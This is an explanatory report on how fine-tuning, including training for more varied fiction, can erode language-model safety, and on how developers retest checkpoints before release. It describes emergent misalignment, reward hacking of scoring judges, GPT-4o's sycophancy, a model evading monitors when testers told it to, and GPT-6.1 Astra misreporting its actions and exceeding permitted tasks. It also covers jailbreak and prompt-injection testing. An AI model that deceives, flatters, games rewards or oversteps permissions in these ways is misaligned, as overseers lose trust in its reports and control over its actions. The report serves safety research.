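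Another explanation is that training changes features inside the model that many tasks share. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into thousands of features that often respond to recognisable themes. Training on harmful advice strengthened features linked to sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened others linked to refusals and to the model's identity as an assistant. Some of these features affected behaviour directly. When the researchers strengthened an assistant-role feature in a Llama model trained on bad medical advice, its misaligned answers fell from 22.9% to 1.7%. But most of the features that shifted had no obvious connection with safety, and only about 20% of the features the researchers selected as promising could cause misalignment.

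### Harmless data can weaken refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) was the first well-known paper to show that ordinary training data can make models refuse fewer harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on Alpaca and Dolly, general collections of instructions and answers, for one pass over the data. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of responses with the worst score.

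| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The models' refusals weakened more for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for most others. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten part of their safety training, or that training purely for helpfulness works against refusing.

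These models are old, but later experiments found a change in the same direction. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on versions of Dolly and Alpaca without safety-related questions. They repeated each run with five random seeds and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests the models fulfilled. The rate rose substantially in every case, but it also varied between seeds. After four passes over Dolly, two Llama models that differed only in their seed fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests.

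It is unclear how much safety behaviour these models had to begin with. The paper calls them instruction-tuned, but it links to releases with the base models' names. If they are base models, part of the rise may come from their learning to follow instructions of any kind.

Fraser and colleagues also tested whether training makes a model more harmful regardless of the data. They trained the Llama model on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions. It ended up only slightly more harmful than before, and much less harmful than when trained on the datasets' answers. How new the text is to the model therefore seems to matter more than the fact that its weights changed. This is mildly encouraging for methods such as DivPO and DARLING, which train a model on answers it has sampled itself. But those methods favour unusual answers, and Fraser and colleagues did not test that kind of selection.

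The number of fulfilled requests is an incomplete measure of harm. On requests for hate speech, fine-tuning on Dolly made the Mistral model's answers more toxic on average and more variable. The Llama model fulfilled more requests after training, but its answers were about as toxic on average as before.

### When the test gives the wrong answer

A later study by the same group found smaller and less consistent effects. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained instruction-tuned versions of four models on five harmless datasets, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A program could check the answers on four of the datasets, so the researchers could pick the most accurate checkpoint, which a developer would probably use. The table shows how many of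 that checkpoint's answers to 1,840 unsafe requests were marked as harmful by Llama Guard, an automatic safety judge.

| Training data | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science10k (science with reasoning) | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| ARC (multiple-choice science) | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
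| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

The rate rose in 11 of the 16 cases and fell in five. The two largest rises, for the Qwen models on ARC, are probably misleading. These models had learned to answer with a single letter and often did so when asked for something dangerous. Llama Guard marked many of these replies as unsafe, although a single letter provides no help. Without those two cases, the largest rise is 7.8 points, far less than the 26 points that Qi and colleagues found for GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca.

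The measured change in safety could also depend on the questions and the judge. After training on GSM8K, Llama 8B's answers were much less harmful than before on the SORRY-Bench questions but more harmful on a set from another benchmark, BeaverTails. As Llama 1B continued training on Alpaca, Llama Guard rated its answers as less harmful, while a second judge rated it as complying with more of the requests. Both ratings can be correct, because a model can respond to a dangerous request with general information or a warning instead of refusing.

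Training for variety could make these problems worse. In some experiments on diversity rewards, models learned to produce nonsense or switch languages, and a safety judge may misclassify such text. A story can also describe a poisoning without explaining how to carry one out, and a judge that marks every such story as harmful would report a safety regression where there was none.

### Emergent misalignment

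Fine-tuning can also change behaviour far outside the subject of the training data. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reported that models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. Models trained on secure code did not, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user's request gave an educational reason for it. The effect therefore depended on the apparent purpose of the code as well as its content.

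Vetter and colleagues reproduced the effect in four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They trained the models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, all written by another language model. Afterwards, 17–35% of the models' answers to eight open-ended questions were misaligned. Training on sound advice about the same subjects produced at most one misaligned answer in 240 (0.42%).

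Training a model on bad medical advice can make it broadly misaligned, even though learning only to give such advice would be enough to fit the data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* found that models can learn the narrow behaviour alone, but that the general one is a more stable and efficient solution.

The spread is uneven, however. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how close 822 prompts were to the training data in the original model's internal activity. Models gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The relation is probably weaker for a single prompt, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer of each model that gave the best result.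 Rewriting advice as code, and code as advice, without changing the content cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

They dispute that one internal "evil" direction explains the effect. In an Olmo model, the directions they found after training on medical advice and on financial advice were similar (average cosine similarity 0.77), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice increased misalignment. These results suggest that a developer cannot rely on one internal signal to detect every kind of regression, though they do not contradict Vetter and colleagues' finding that individual features affect behaviour.

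### How far these results apply to creative writing

In most of the data from these experiments, the model gives a user bad advice as if it were sincere, whereas a novelist who asks for a villain's speech wants a convincing villain. The speech is closer to the insecure code requested for an educational purpose, which caused no broad misalignment. This comparison is an inference, because the experiments did not include stories.

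Vetter and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of fiction. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features behind misalignment, and found many texts about villains, domination and manipulation. Training on these human-written texts, after light editing, did not reliably cause misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a run that also made 32% of the answers incoherent. When a language model wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, the rate reached 10.8%, with far fewer incoherent answers. The experiment did not separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of the language model's phrasing, so either may explain the difference. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the trained model was slightly incoherent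 or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

Training a model on unusual tastes may carry more risk than training it on dark subject matter. Woodruff, in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unpopular tastes in music, architecture and other fields. None of these answers was obviously harmful, but the trained model gave misaligned answers to the usual questions 15.9% of the time. Training on popular tastes, as a control, had a notably smaller effect. The work is a forum research note, and a reader pointed out that the model might have learned to say unpopular things in general, some of which are harmful.

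Woodruff's result suggests a risk for any method that trains a model to always favour unusual choices. A model that always praises unpopular music is no more varied than one that always praises popular music. A method that spreads probability over both popular and unpopular choices would give a different training signal, and the experiment does not show whether it would also cause misalignment.

The reward used in training may affect safety behaviour as much as the subject matter does. The forum post *emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* describes an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which models learned to exploit the scoring of harmless tasks, including poetry. The models then behaved badly on unrelated tasks, for example by fantasising about setting up dictatorships. Creative-writing judges are easy to exploit, so a developer who trains a model on a judge's scores may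 also teach it to cheat.

### Direct measurements from role-play and fiction

The closest measurements come from models trained to play characters or write fiction, not from models trained for variety. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 95 copies of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, each to play a different character. The average role-play score, which measures overlap with reference answers, rose from 19.6 to 27.3, while the share of harmful requests that the models refused fell from 98.5% to 74.8%.

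The loss was greater for more villainous characters, but even a heroic character can weaken refusals. In the paper's example, a model playing Po, the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, used the character's playful tone to justify harmful actions. Each copy of the model learned to imitate only one character, which makes its answers more specialised but not necessarily more varied. It is therefore an inference that the result also applies to a model trained to write many kinds of story.

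Fiction training can also make a model reproduce text that it memorised during pre-training. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on a fiction-writing task that a commercial writing assistant might use. Before this training, GPT-4o's output matched an average of 7.4% of the words in 81 copyrighted test books. After training on books by other authors, the three models' output matched an average of 48.5%, and 85–90% in the worst cases.

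These averages overstate long copying because they include matches as short as five words. Of the matched words, 77% were in runs of five to nine words and 5.6% in runs of at least 50. But some runs were longer than 460 words, whereas GPT-4o's longest run before training was 26 words. On one test book, training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, had about the same effect as training on a modern author, while training on synthetic stories had very little.

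Human-written stories thus look safer than synthetic text for emergent misalignment but riskier for copyright. Training on them did not reliably cause misalignment in Vetter and colleagues' experiments, but it led models to reproduce copyrighted text again in those of Liu and colleagues. The copyright risk complicates the advice to restore variety by training on a wider range of human writing.

### The long tail contains unwanted answers too

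Liu and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-405B. The base model readily reproduced memorised books, the post-trained version hardly did, and training on fiction restored most of the ability. They conclude that alignment hides memorised text without removing it. Post-training makes many outputs unlikely, including unusual plots, copied passages and answers to dangerous requests. A method that makes unlikely outputs more likely can bring back any of these.

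Suppose a model can give four answers to a request for a crime story. Three are acceptable plots, and the fourth includes usable instructions for the crime. The "flattened" column shows the starting probabilities recalculated at temperature 2. The last two columns show the optimal probabilities when the reward makes all approved answers equally likely, as MARA does, and the penalty for moving away from the reference model is weak.

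| Answer | Start | Flattened | Equal, checker correct | Equal, checker approves the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plot | 90% | 69.0% | 33.3% | 25% |
| Second plot | 9% | 21.8% | 33.3% | 25% |
| Third plot | 0.9% | 6.9% | 33.3% | 25% |
| Usable instructions | 0.1% | 2.3% | almost 0% | 25% |

Flattening the probabilities makes the unwanted answer 23 times as likely. Rewarding variety among acceptable answers can remove it while making the rare third plot much more likely. But this depends on a checker that detects the dangerous instructions. If the checker approves them by mistake, they become 250 times as likely. An ordinary reward with the same mistake would leave them at 0.1%, because rewarding all four answers equally keeps their original proportions. A judge of literary quality is not a suitable checker, because a well-written story can contain usable instructions.

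The choice of training prompts also matters. Developers usually want a model to refuse a dangerous request every time, but a reward for variety would penalise that consistency. Suppose a DARLING-style reward, which multiplies quality by variety, scores seven refusals and one harmful answer, with quality scores of 8 for each refusal and 2 for the harmful answer. Each refusal differs from only one of the other seven answers, so its reward is 8 × 1/7, or 1.14. The harmful answer differs from all seven and earns 2. Giving the harmful answer a quality score of 0 fixes this example, because its reward is then also 0. A developer could also exclude such prompts from the variety reward. With either fix, training for variety on other prompts could still weaken refusals, because it changes weights that refusals also depend on.

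Sampling experiments only partly support the link between a model's unlikely outputs and harm. Fraser and colleagues found that their fine-tuned Llama models had a higher average harmfulness score at temperature 0.7 than at 0, where the software always picks the most likely token, but the ranges across random seeds overlapped. Temperature had no clear effect on the Mistral models. Whether more variety brings more harm seems to depend on what a particular model's unlikely outputs contain.

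### Protecting safe behaviour during training

The simplest protection is to mix examples of safe refusals into the training data, so that the model is still trained to refuse. Qi and colleagues added such examples to the Alpaca dataset when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo. The harmfulness rate, which was 5.5% before fine-tuning, rose to 31.8% with no safety examples, 21.8% with 250, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000. Adding more examples did not steadily lower the rate, and the best result, with 500, prevented 46% of the increase.

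Zhao and colleagues compared this approach with their own method, SaRFT. SaRFT identifies the role-play examples most likely to weaken safety and adds a KL penalty that keeps the model's answers on those examples close to its original ones. The table gives average refusal rates on three sets of harmful requests for models trained on ten characters, with role-play scores in brackets.

| Model | Before | Ordinary training | Safety examples added | SaRFT |
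|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 95.1% (21.5) | 73.0% (26.6) | 76.7% (27.1) | 87.1% (26.9) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.3% (18.8) | 81.3% (26.4) | 82.7% (26.8) | 92.0% (26.3) |
| Gemma-2 9B | 98.1% (19.9) | 91.4% (28.6) | 87.8% (28.5) | 95.2% (28.7) |

Adding safety examples helped slightly on two models, but Gemma refused less often with them than without. SaRFT preserved much more safety with little or no drop in the role-play score, though no model returned to its original refusal rate. The role-play score does not measure how varied a model's answers are, so SaRFT's penalty may still have reduced variety.

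*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that a KL penalty reduced misalignment outside the training subject by about 95%. The penalty required little extra computation, but it greatly hindered learning on tasks that required a large change from the original model. It did not seem to hinder a more realistic task. The paper recommends interleaving carefully selected safety examples with the training data, which reduced misalignment and still let the model learn. The extra computation grows in proportion to the number of examples added.

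Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts the weights after training, and found that it reduced harmfulness after mathematics training but not after science training. It uses the difference between the base model's weights and those of its aligned version to limit changes that might undo the alignment. On Llama 8B after mathematics training, harmfulness fell from 6.9% to 3.2% with the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint, and accuracy fell by 0.7 points. After science training, harmfulness rose from 3.6% to 6.7% with the most accurate checkpoint, and accuracy fell by 4.1 points.

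Some regressions are easy to reverse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But this kind of repair is more fine-tuning, and its examples could narrow the model's writing again.

In creative training, a KL penalty on every prompt would preserve a narrow model's repetitive stories along with its safety behaviour. A developer could instead apply the penalty only to safety-related prompts, leaving the model's stories free to change. SaRFT's results suggest that a selective penalty can work for role-play, but a test for creative diversity would have to measure both refusals and story variety in the same trained model.

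## What must be tested again, and what it costs

Training a model to write more varied stories produces a new checkpoint, and the old checkpoint's safety results don't apply to it. Developers rarely start over, though. They repeat most of their automatic tests on the new weights but keep many safeguards and much of the analysis behind them. The hard part is deciding in advance what a change could have affected.

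### From checkpoint to release

Developers report their tests in system cards, which they publish alongside a model. Two of OpenAI's cards from 2026 are *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, which covers a new flagship model, and *GPT-5.6*, which covers a smaller release, the August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. Together they describe most of the checks that a checkpoint goes through before release.

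Refusal tests use difficult conversations, many based on real ones that earlier models handled badly. OpenAI counts the share of responses that stay within its policies, with the product's outer filters switched off so that the score measures only the model. For Astra, it also measured over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first measure, even though it would also reject a crime novelist's harmless requests.

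Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in an area needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. For the August update, OpenAI ran capability tests at the highest reasoning effort, to find an upper limit, and safety tests at the lowest, which is closest to how most people use ChatGPT. One checkpoint can therefore need testing at several settings.

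Alignment tests check how a model behaves when it can act by itself, for example whether it stays within its permissions and reports its actions honestly. OpenAI made some of these tests a condition for wider internal use of Astra. It also replayed more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, and found about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol.

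In red-teaming, people or other models attack the new model. OpenAI replays jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals) that worked on earlier models, then searches for new ones. The replay makes the new model look more resistant than it is, because the old attacks were chosen for beating its predecessors. To check that the model also resists unfamiliar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts in each fixed test from an attacker model that had supplied no training data.

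A harder test lets the attacker adapt over several turns, and the model passes only if it resists all n attempts, which is much stricter than an average. On one test of prompt injection, in which outside content such as a web page contains hidden instructions, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. A model with that probability of resisting each attack would resist all of 100 independent attacks only 81% of the time.

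How well a model's external filters and monitors work depends on its output. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, and that it could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. A monitor that worked on the old checkpoint may therefore miss more on the new one. A filter tuned on repetitive stories could also miss more when stories are varied, so a developer would need to measure its error rates again.

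Finally, someone has to approve the release. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's assessment of catastrophic risks is adequate. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs one safety review before internal use and another before public release.

### Which earlier results carry over

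In August, OpenAI gave the updated models the same Preparedness levels as the July versions and kept the same safeguards, but it ran new tests to justify this. The table compares the new GPT-5.6 Sol with the model it replaced in ChatGPT, the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant. Each figure is the share of responses that stayed within policy.

| Test | June model | August model |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 97.0% | 91.4% |
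| Gore | 82.7% | 76.5% |
| Extremism | 94.3% | 90.6% |
| Self-harm, in long simulated conversations | 96.7% | 90.1% |
| Eating disorders, users under 18 | 63.5% | 80.8% |

OpenAI describes the declines for sexual content, gore and self-harm as statistically significant. On the self-harm test, the share of messages that broke policy rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI still released the model. It relied on an extra filter for graphic sexual content. For self-harm, it cited trials with real users, which had shown no increase in bad responses. The test used deliberately difficult conversations, so both self-harm results can be right, but OpenAI had not yet explained the difference.

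The last row suggests that some of these tests are small. OpenAI reports no statistically significant differences on the tests for users under 18, even though the score in that row rose by 17 points. A gap that large would be significant at the usual 5% level with about 50 independent answers per model. Either the test had very few independent cases or OpenAI's statement is too broad.

Developers can reuse old safeguards more easily than old scores. OpenAI warns that its policies, automatic graders and test questions change over time, so scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with new ones. For a fair comparison, a developer also has to run the old checkpoint through the current tests. A model's results can change even if its weights stay the same. In September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a medical benchmark after finding that it had misconfigured the test,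 and it retested Astra on updated alignment evaluations.

Follow-on models often get a shorter document, but not necessarily fewer tests. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes the safeguards for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as those for earlier models in the series. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, has separate sections on unsafe requests, jailbreaks, prompt injection, mental health, factual errors and alignment.

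### What triggers a new risk assessment

The company frameworks for catastrophic risk do not call for a new assessment of every checkpoint. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes an extra analysis if it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than any model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. It also publishes one within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally could pose misalignment or automated-research risks that "significantly exceed" those of the models already analysed. It can assess similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping.

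OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to a new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks existing safeguards do not cover. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so this wording may soon change. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework calls for another assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

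These triggers mostly concern a model's capabilities, but training for variety is more likely to change how it tends to behave. A new checkpoint that is no better at chemistry or hacking but refuses fewer dangerous requests might not meet any of the capability triggers, although Anthropic's would apply if the company judged the misalignment risk to be significantly higher. The developer would have to catch the change with its ordinary refusal and alignment tests.

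A developer also has to test a checkpoint to know whether it is more capable than the last one. In practice, the developer has to run some shorter set of tests first, and the triggers determine when it must write a full risk analysis.

### How many samples rule out a rare failure

Even a complete set of tests can miss a rare failure. If a model fails with probability p on each independent sample, the chance of seeing no failures in n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. If no failures are seen, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. This is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

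| Samples with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 54,000 | 1 in 18,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer would then need about 474,000 samples to lower it to 1 in 100,000. Even at that rate, a service that answers 100 million requests a day would produce 1,000 such failures daily.

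Comparing two checkpoints also takes many samples. Suppose the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 23,500 answers from each checkpoint. A test with a few hundred questions can detect a collapse in refusals, but it would probably miss an increase this small.

Short answers cost less to generate than to have people check. At 500 tokens each and $10 per million tokens, 300,000 answers cost $1,500, but a person spending one minute on each would need 5,000 hours to check them. An automatic judge is much faster, but one that wrongly flags 1 answer in 1,000 would leave 300 false alarms to investigate. If it missed half of the real failures, the upper bound would double to about 6/n. Agent tasks are slow to run as well as to check. At half an hour each, 300,000 of them would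 take 150,000 hours to run.

### Why a varied model needs more answers per prompt

A repetitive model and a varied model can both have an average failure rate of 1% on the same 100 prompts. The repetitive model might always fail on one prompt and never on the others, while the varied model has a 1% chance of failing on each prompt.

Testing one answer to each of the 100 prompts is certain to expose the repetitive model's failure, but has only a 63% chance of exposing any failure by the varied model. To have a 95% chance of seeing the varied model fail on a particular prompt, a tester needs 299 answers to it. The difference also matters to users who retry a prompt. The repetitive model will never fail on 99 of the prompts, however often a user retries them, while the varied model has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts at any prompt.

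Repeated answers are not fully independent, however, because they share a prompt. Statisticians often adjust for this with an effective sample size:

effective samples = n / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of answers, k is the number per prompt, and ρ measures how strongly failures cluster by prompt. ρ is 0 when the prompt makes no difference and 1 when every answer to a prompt has the same outcome. Suppose a developer collects 300 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and none of them fail. If ρ is 0.1, the 300,000 answers are equivalent to only about 9,700 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 1 in 3,200, instead of the 1 in 100,000 it would be if ρ were 0. If ρ is 0.01, the bound is about 1 in 25,000. A varied model needs more answers per prompt, but each extra answer can also be more informative, because variety can lower ρ.

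More samples do not help if the test prompts differ from real use. Attackers look for the prompts on which a model fails, and a developer learns little about those prompts from a random sample of ordinary requests. A developer who fixes every failure on a test set and then repeats the same test will also overestimate how well the model performs. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added a note that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

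### Forecasting failures that tests don't show

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failures before one occurs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each of a set of queries was to produce an unwanted response. These probabilities differ even if none of the queries produces one in testing. The researchers measured how the highest probability grew as they added queries, then extrapolated using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. They report accurate forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

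Forecasting reduces the number of samples a developer needs, but the forecast holds only if future queries resemble the tested ones. It also relies on probabilities estimated from one set of weights, so a developer would have to estimate them again for a new checkpoint.

OpenAI pursues the same goal by replaying Codex tasks, which Astra's system card lists as a way to forecast misaligned behaviour in deployment. Replaying real tasks avoids much of the mismatch between tests and use, at least for tasks of the same kind. But finding no cases of a particular failure in 54,000 tasks would show only that its rate is probably below about 1 in 18,000, and results on coding tasks are weak evidence of how a model would behave while writing fiction.

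### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The case is relevant to training for variety because OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new reward.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first account, quoted in a post called *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on its community forum,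 OpenAI gave the simpler explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Changes that pass tests separately can fail together. Suppose a frank answer earns 0.2 more reward than a flattering one, and each of two changes reduces that lead by 0.12. Either change alone leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.08, but both together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.04, and training starts to favour it. A diversity reward added to an existing training mixture could reverse a small lead in the same way, so a developer has to test the checkpoint trained with all the changes as well as each change alone.

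OpenAI did test the combined model. The automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody specifically flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. It trusted the positive results over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

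OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had no release test for the behaviour that changed, so repeating every existing test would not have prevented this failure. It has since added sycophancy tests to the release process, and it can now block a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates. These changes came after users had seen the failure, and a model that writes in unfamiliar ways could fail in another way that nobody has thought to measure.

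### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, having planned to launch it in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

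Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved in another respect. It was less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task became difficult, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions, according to the article. Training for one desirable quality may therefore have weakened another, although OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates the two.

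The timing is strong evidence against reusing one version's alignment results for the next. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, it reported that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Less than four weeks later, it withheld the next version, partly because that version did poorly at staying within scope. The news reports give no scores, so the size of the decline is unknown.

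Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it with more reinforcement learning. GPT-6.1 Terra followed on October 26, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, covers new versions of both Astra and Sol. The next day, OpenAI still cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back.

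### Legal duties after a modification

The main laws on advanced models don't require a developer to repeat every test after every change either. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a model provider's duties only if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out that figure, the cutoff is one-third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or one-third of 10²³ for any other.

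Few diversity methods would come close to the legal threshold of one-third of the original training compute. Olmo 3's base model was trained on about 6.1 trillion tokens, so reaching the threshold would take about 2 trillion more tokens at the same compute per token. The Think line's fine-tuning used 2.3 million worked solutions. If each were 10,000 tokens long, one pass over them would total 23 billion tokens, or about 0.4% of the original training. The experiments on safety regression used far less data than that, so a modification can have serious effects and still be well below the threshold.

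The one-third rule does not exempt a company that retrains its own model. The guidelines treat later training by the same provider as part of one model's life, so if the model counts as a systemic risk, the company must continue to assess and reduce that risk. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice calls for signatories to update their safety report when they have reason to think the report's justification no longer holds.

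California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law sets no numerical test for "substantially", but developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must explain in a public framework how they decide what qualifies. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet the Californian law and the EU Code.

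New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law. Developers in both states will therefore have wide discretion over which updates count, and a company could reasonably treat a light fine-tune for fiction as too small to report.

### Does every change require every test?

It is well supported that any new checkpoint needs new measurements of its behaviour. But not every change to the weights forces a developer to repeat the whole process, either in practice or by law. Developers reuse safeguards, threat analyses and test questions, and their frameworks allow them to assess similar models together.

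One argument for testing in proportion to the change is that developers update models often. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both May and June 2026. If every update needed months of expert review, developers would release improvements less often, including safety improvements, and would have less expert time for the updates most likely to be dangerous. A model trained for a few hours on short stories is unlikely to have learned how to design a pathogen, so a quick screen for new capabilities may be enough.

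The main objection is that the size of a training change doesn't reliably predict how much the model's behaviour will change. OpenAI expected the sycophantic update to be fairly subtle, and afterwards concluded that no launch is really small. Training on apparently harmless data can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and the size of this effect varies even between runs that differ only in their random seed.

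Small losses can also add up across updates. On OpenAI's test for sexual content involving minors, GPT-5.5 Instant's May update stayed within policy 99.1% of the time, its June update 93.9%, and the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol 92.2%. OpenAI compared the August model with the June one and did not list this category among the significant declines, but the score had fallen almost 7 points since May. Developers can catch gradual declines by comparing each checkpoint with a fixed earlier one as well as with the one just before it.

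For a model that a developer has fine-tuned to write more varied fiction, the evidence supports a division along these lines:

| Check | What can carry over | What needs new measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and over-refusals | Questions and policies | All scores, with many answers per prompt |
| Dangerous capabilities | Threat analysis and, if a screen finds no gain, the full assessment | The screen |
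| Alignment | Test scenarios | All scores |
| Red-teaming | Known attacks | Results of those attacks, and a search for new ones that use fiction |
| Filters and monitors | Design | Error rates on the new model's writing |
| Approval | The decision process | The decision |

Screening saves the most work in the dangerous-capability row, because the full assessment needs specialists. A wrong guess there could also do the most harm. A sensible developer would therefore set a low threshold for calling in the specialists, and would set it before seeing the results.

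It is hard to say how much this would save, because the companies publish little about what testing costs. OpenAI says only that monitoring Astra for misalignment in public use has a "significant compute cost". Some published durations give a sense of scale. Anthropic's policy gives outside reviewers of a Risk Report 30 days to comment. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that tests could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI released the model 27 days later, after strengthening its safeguards.

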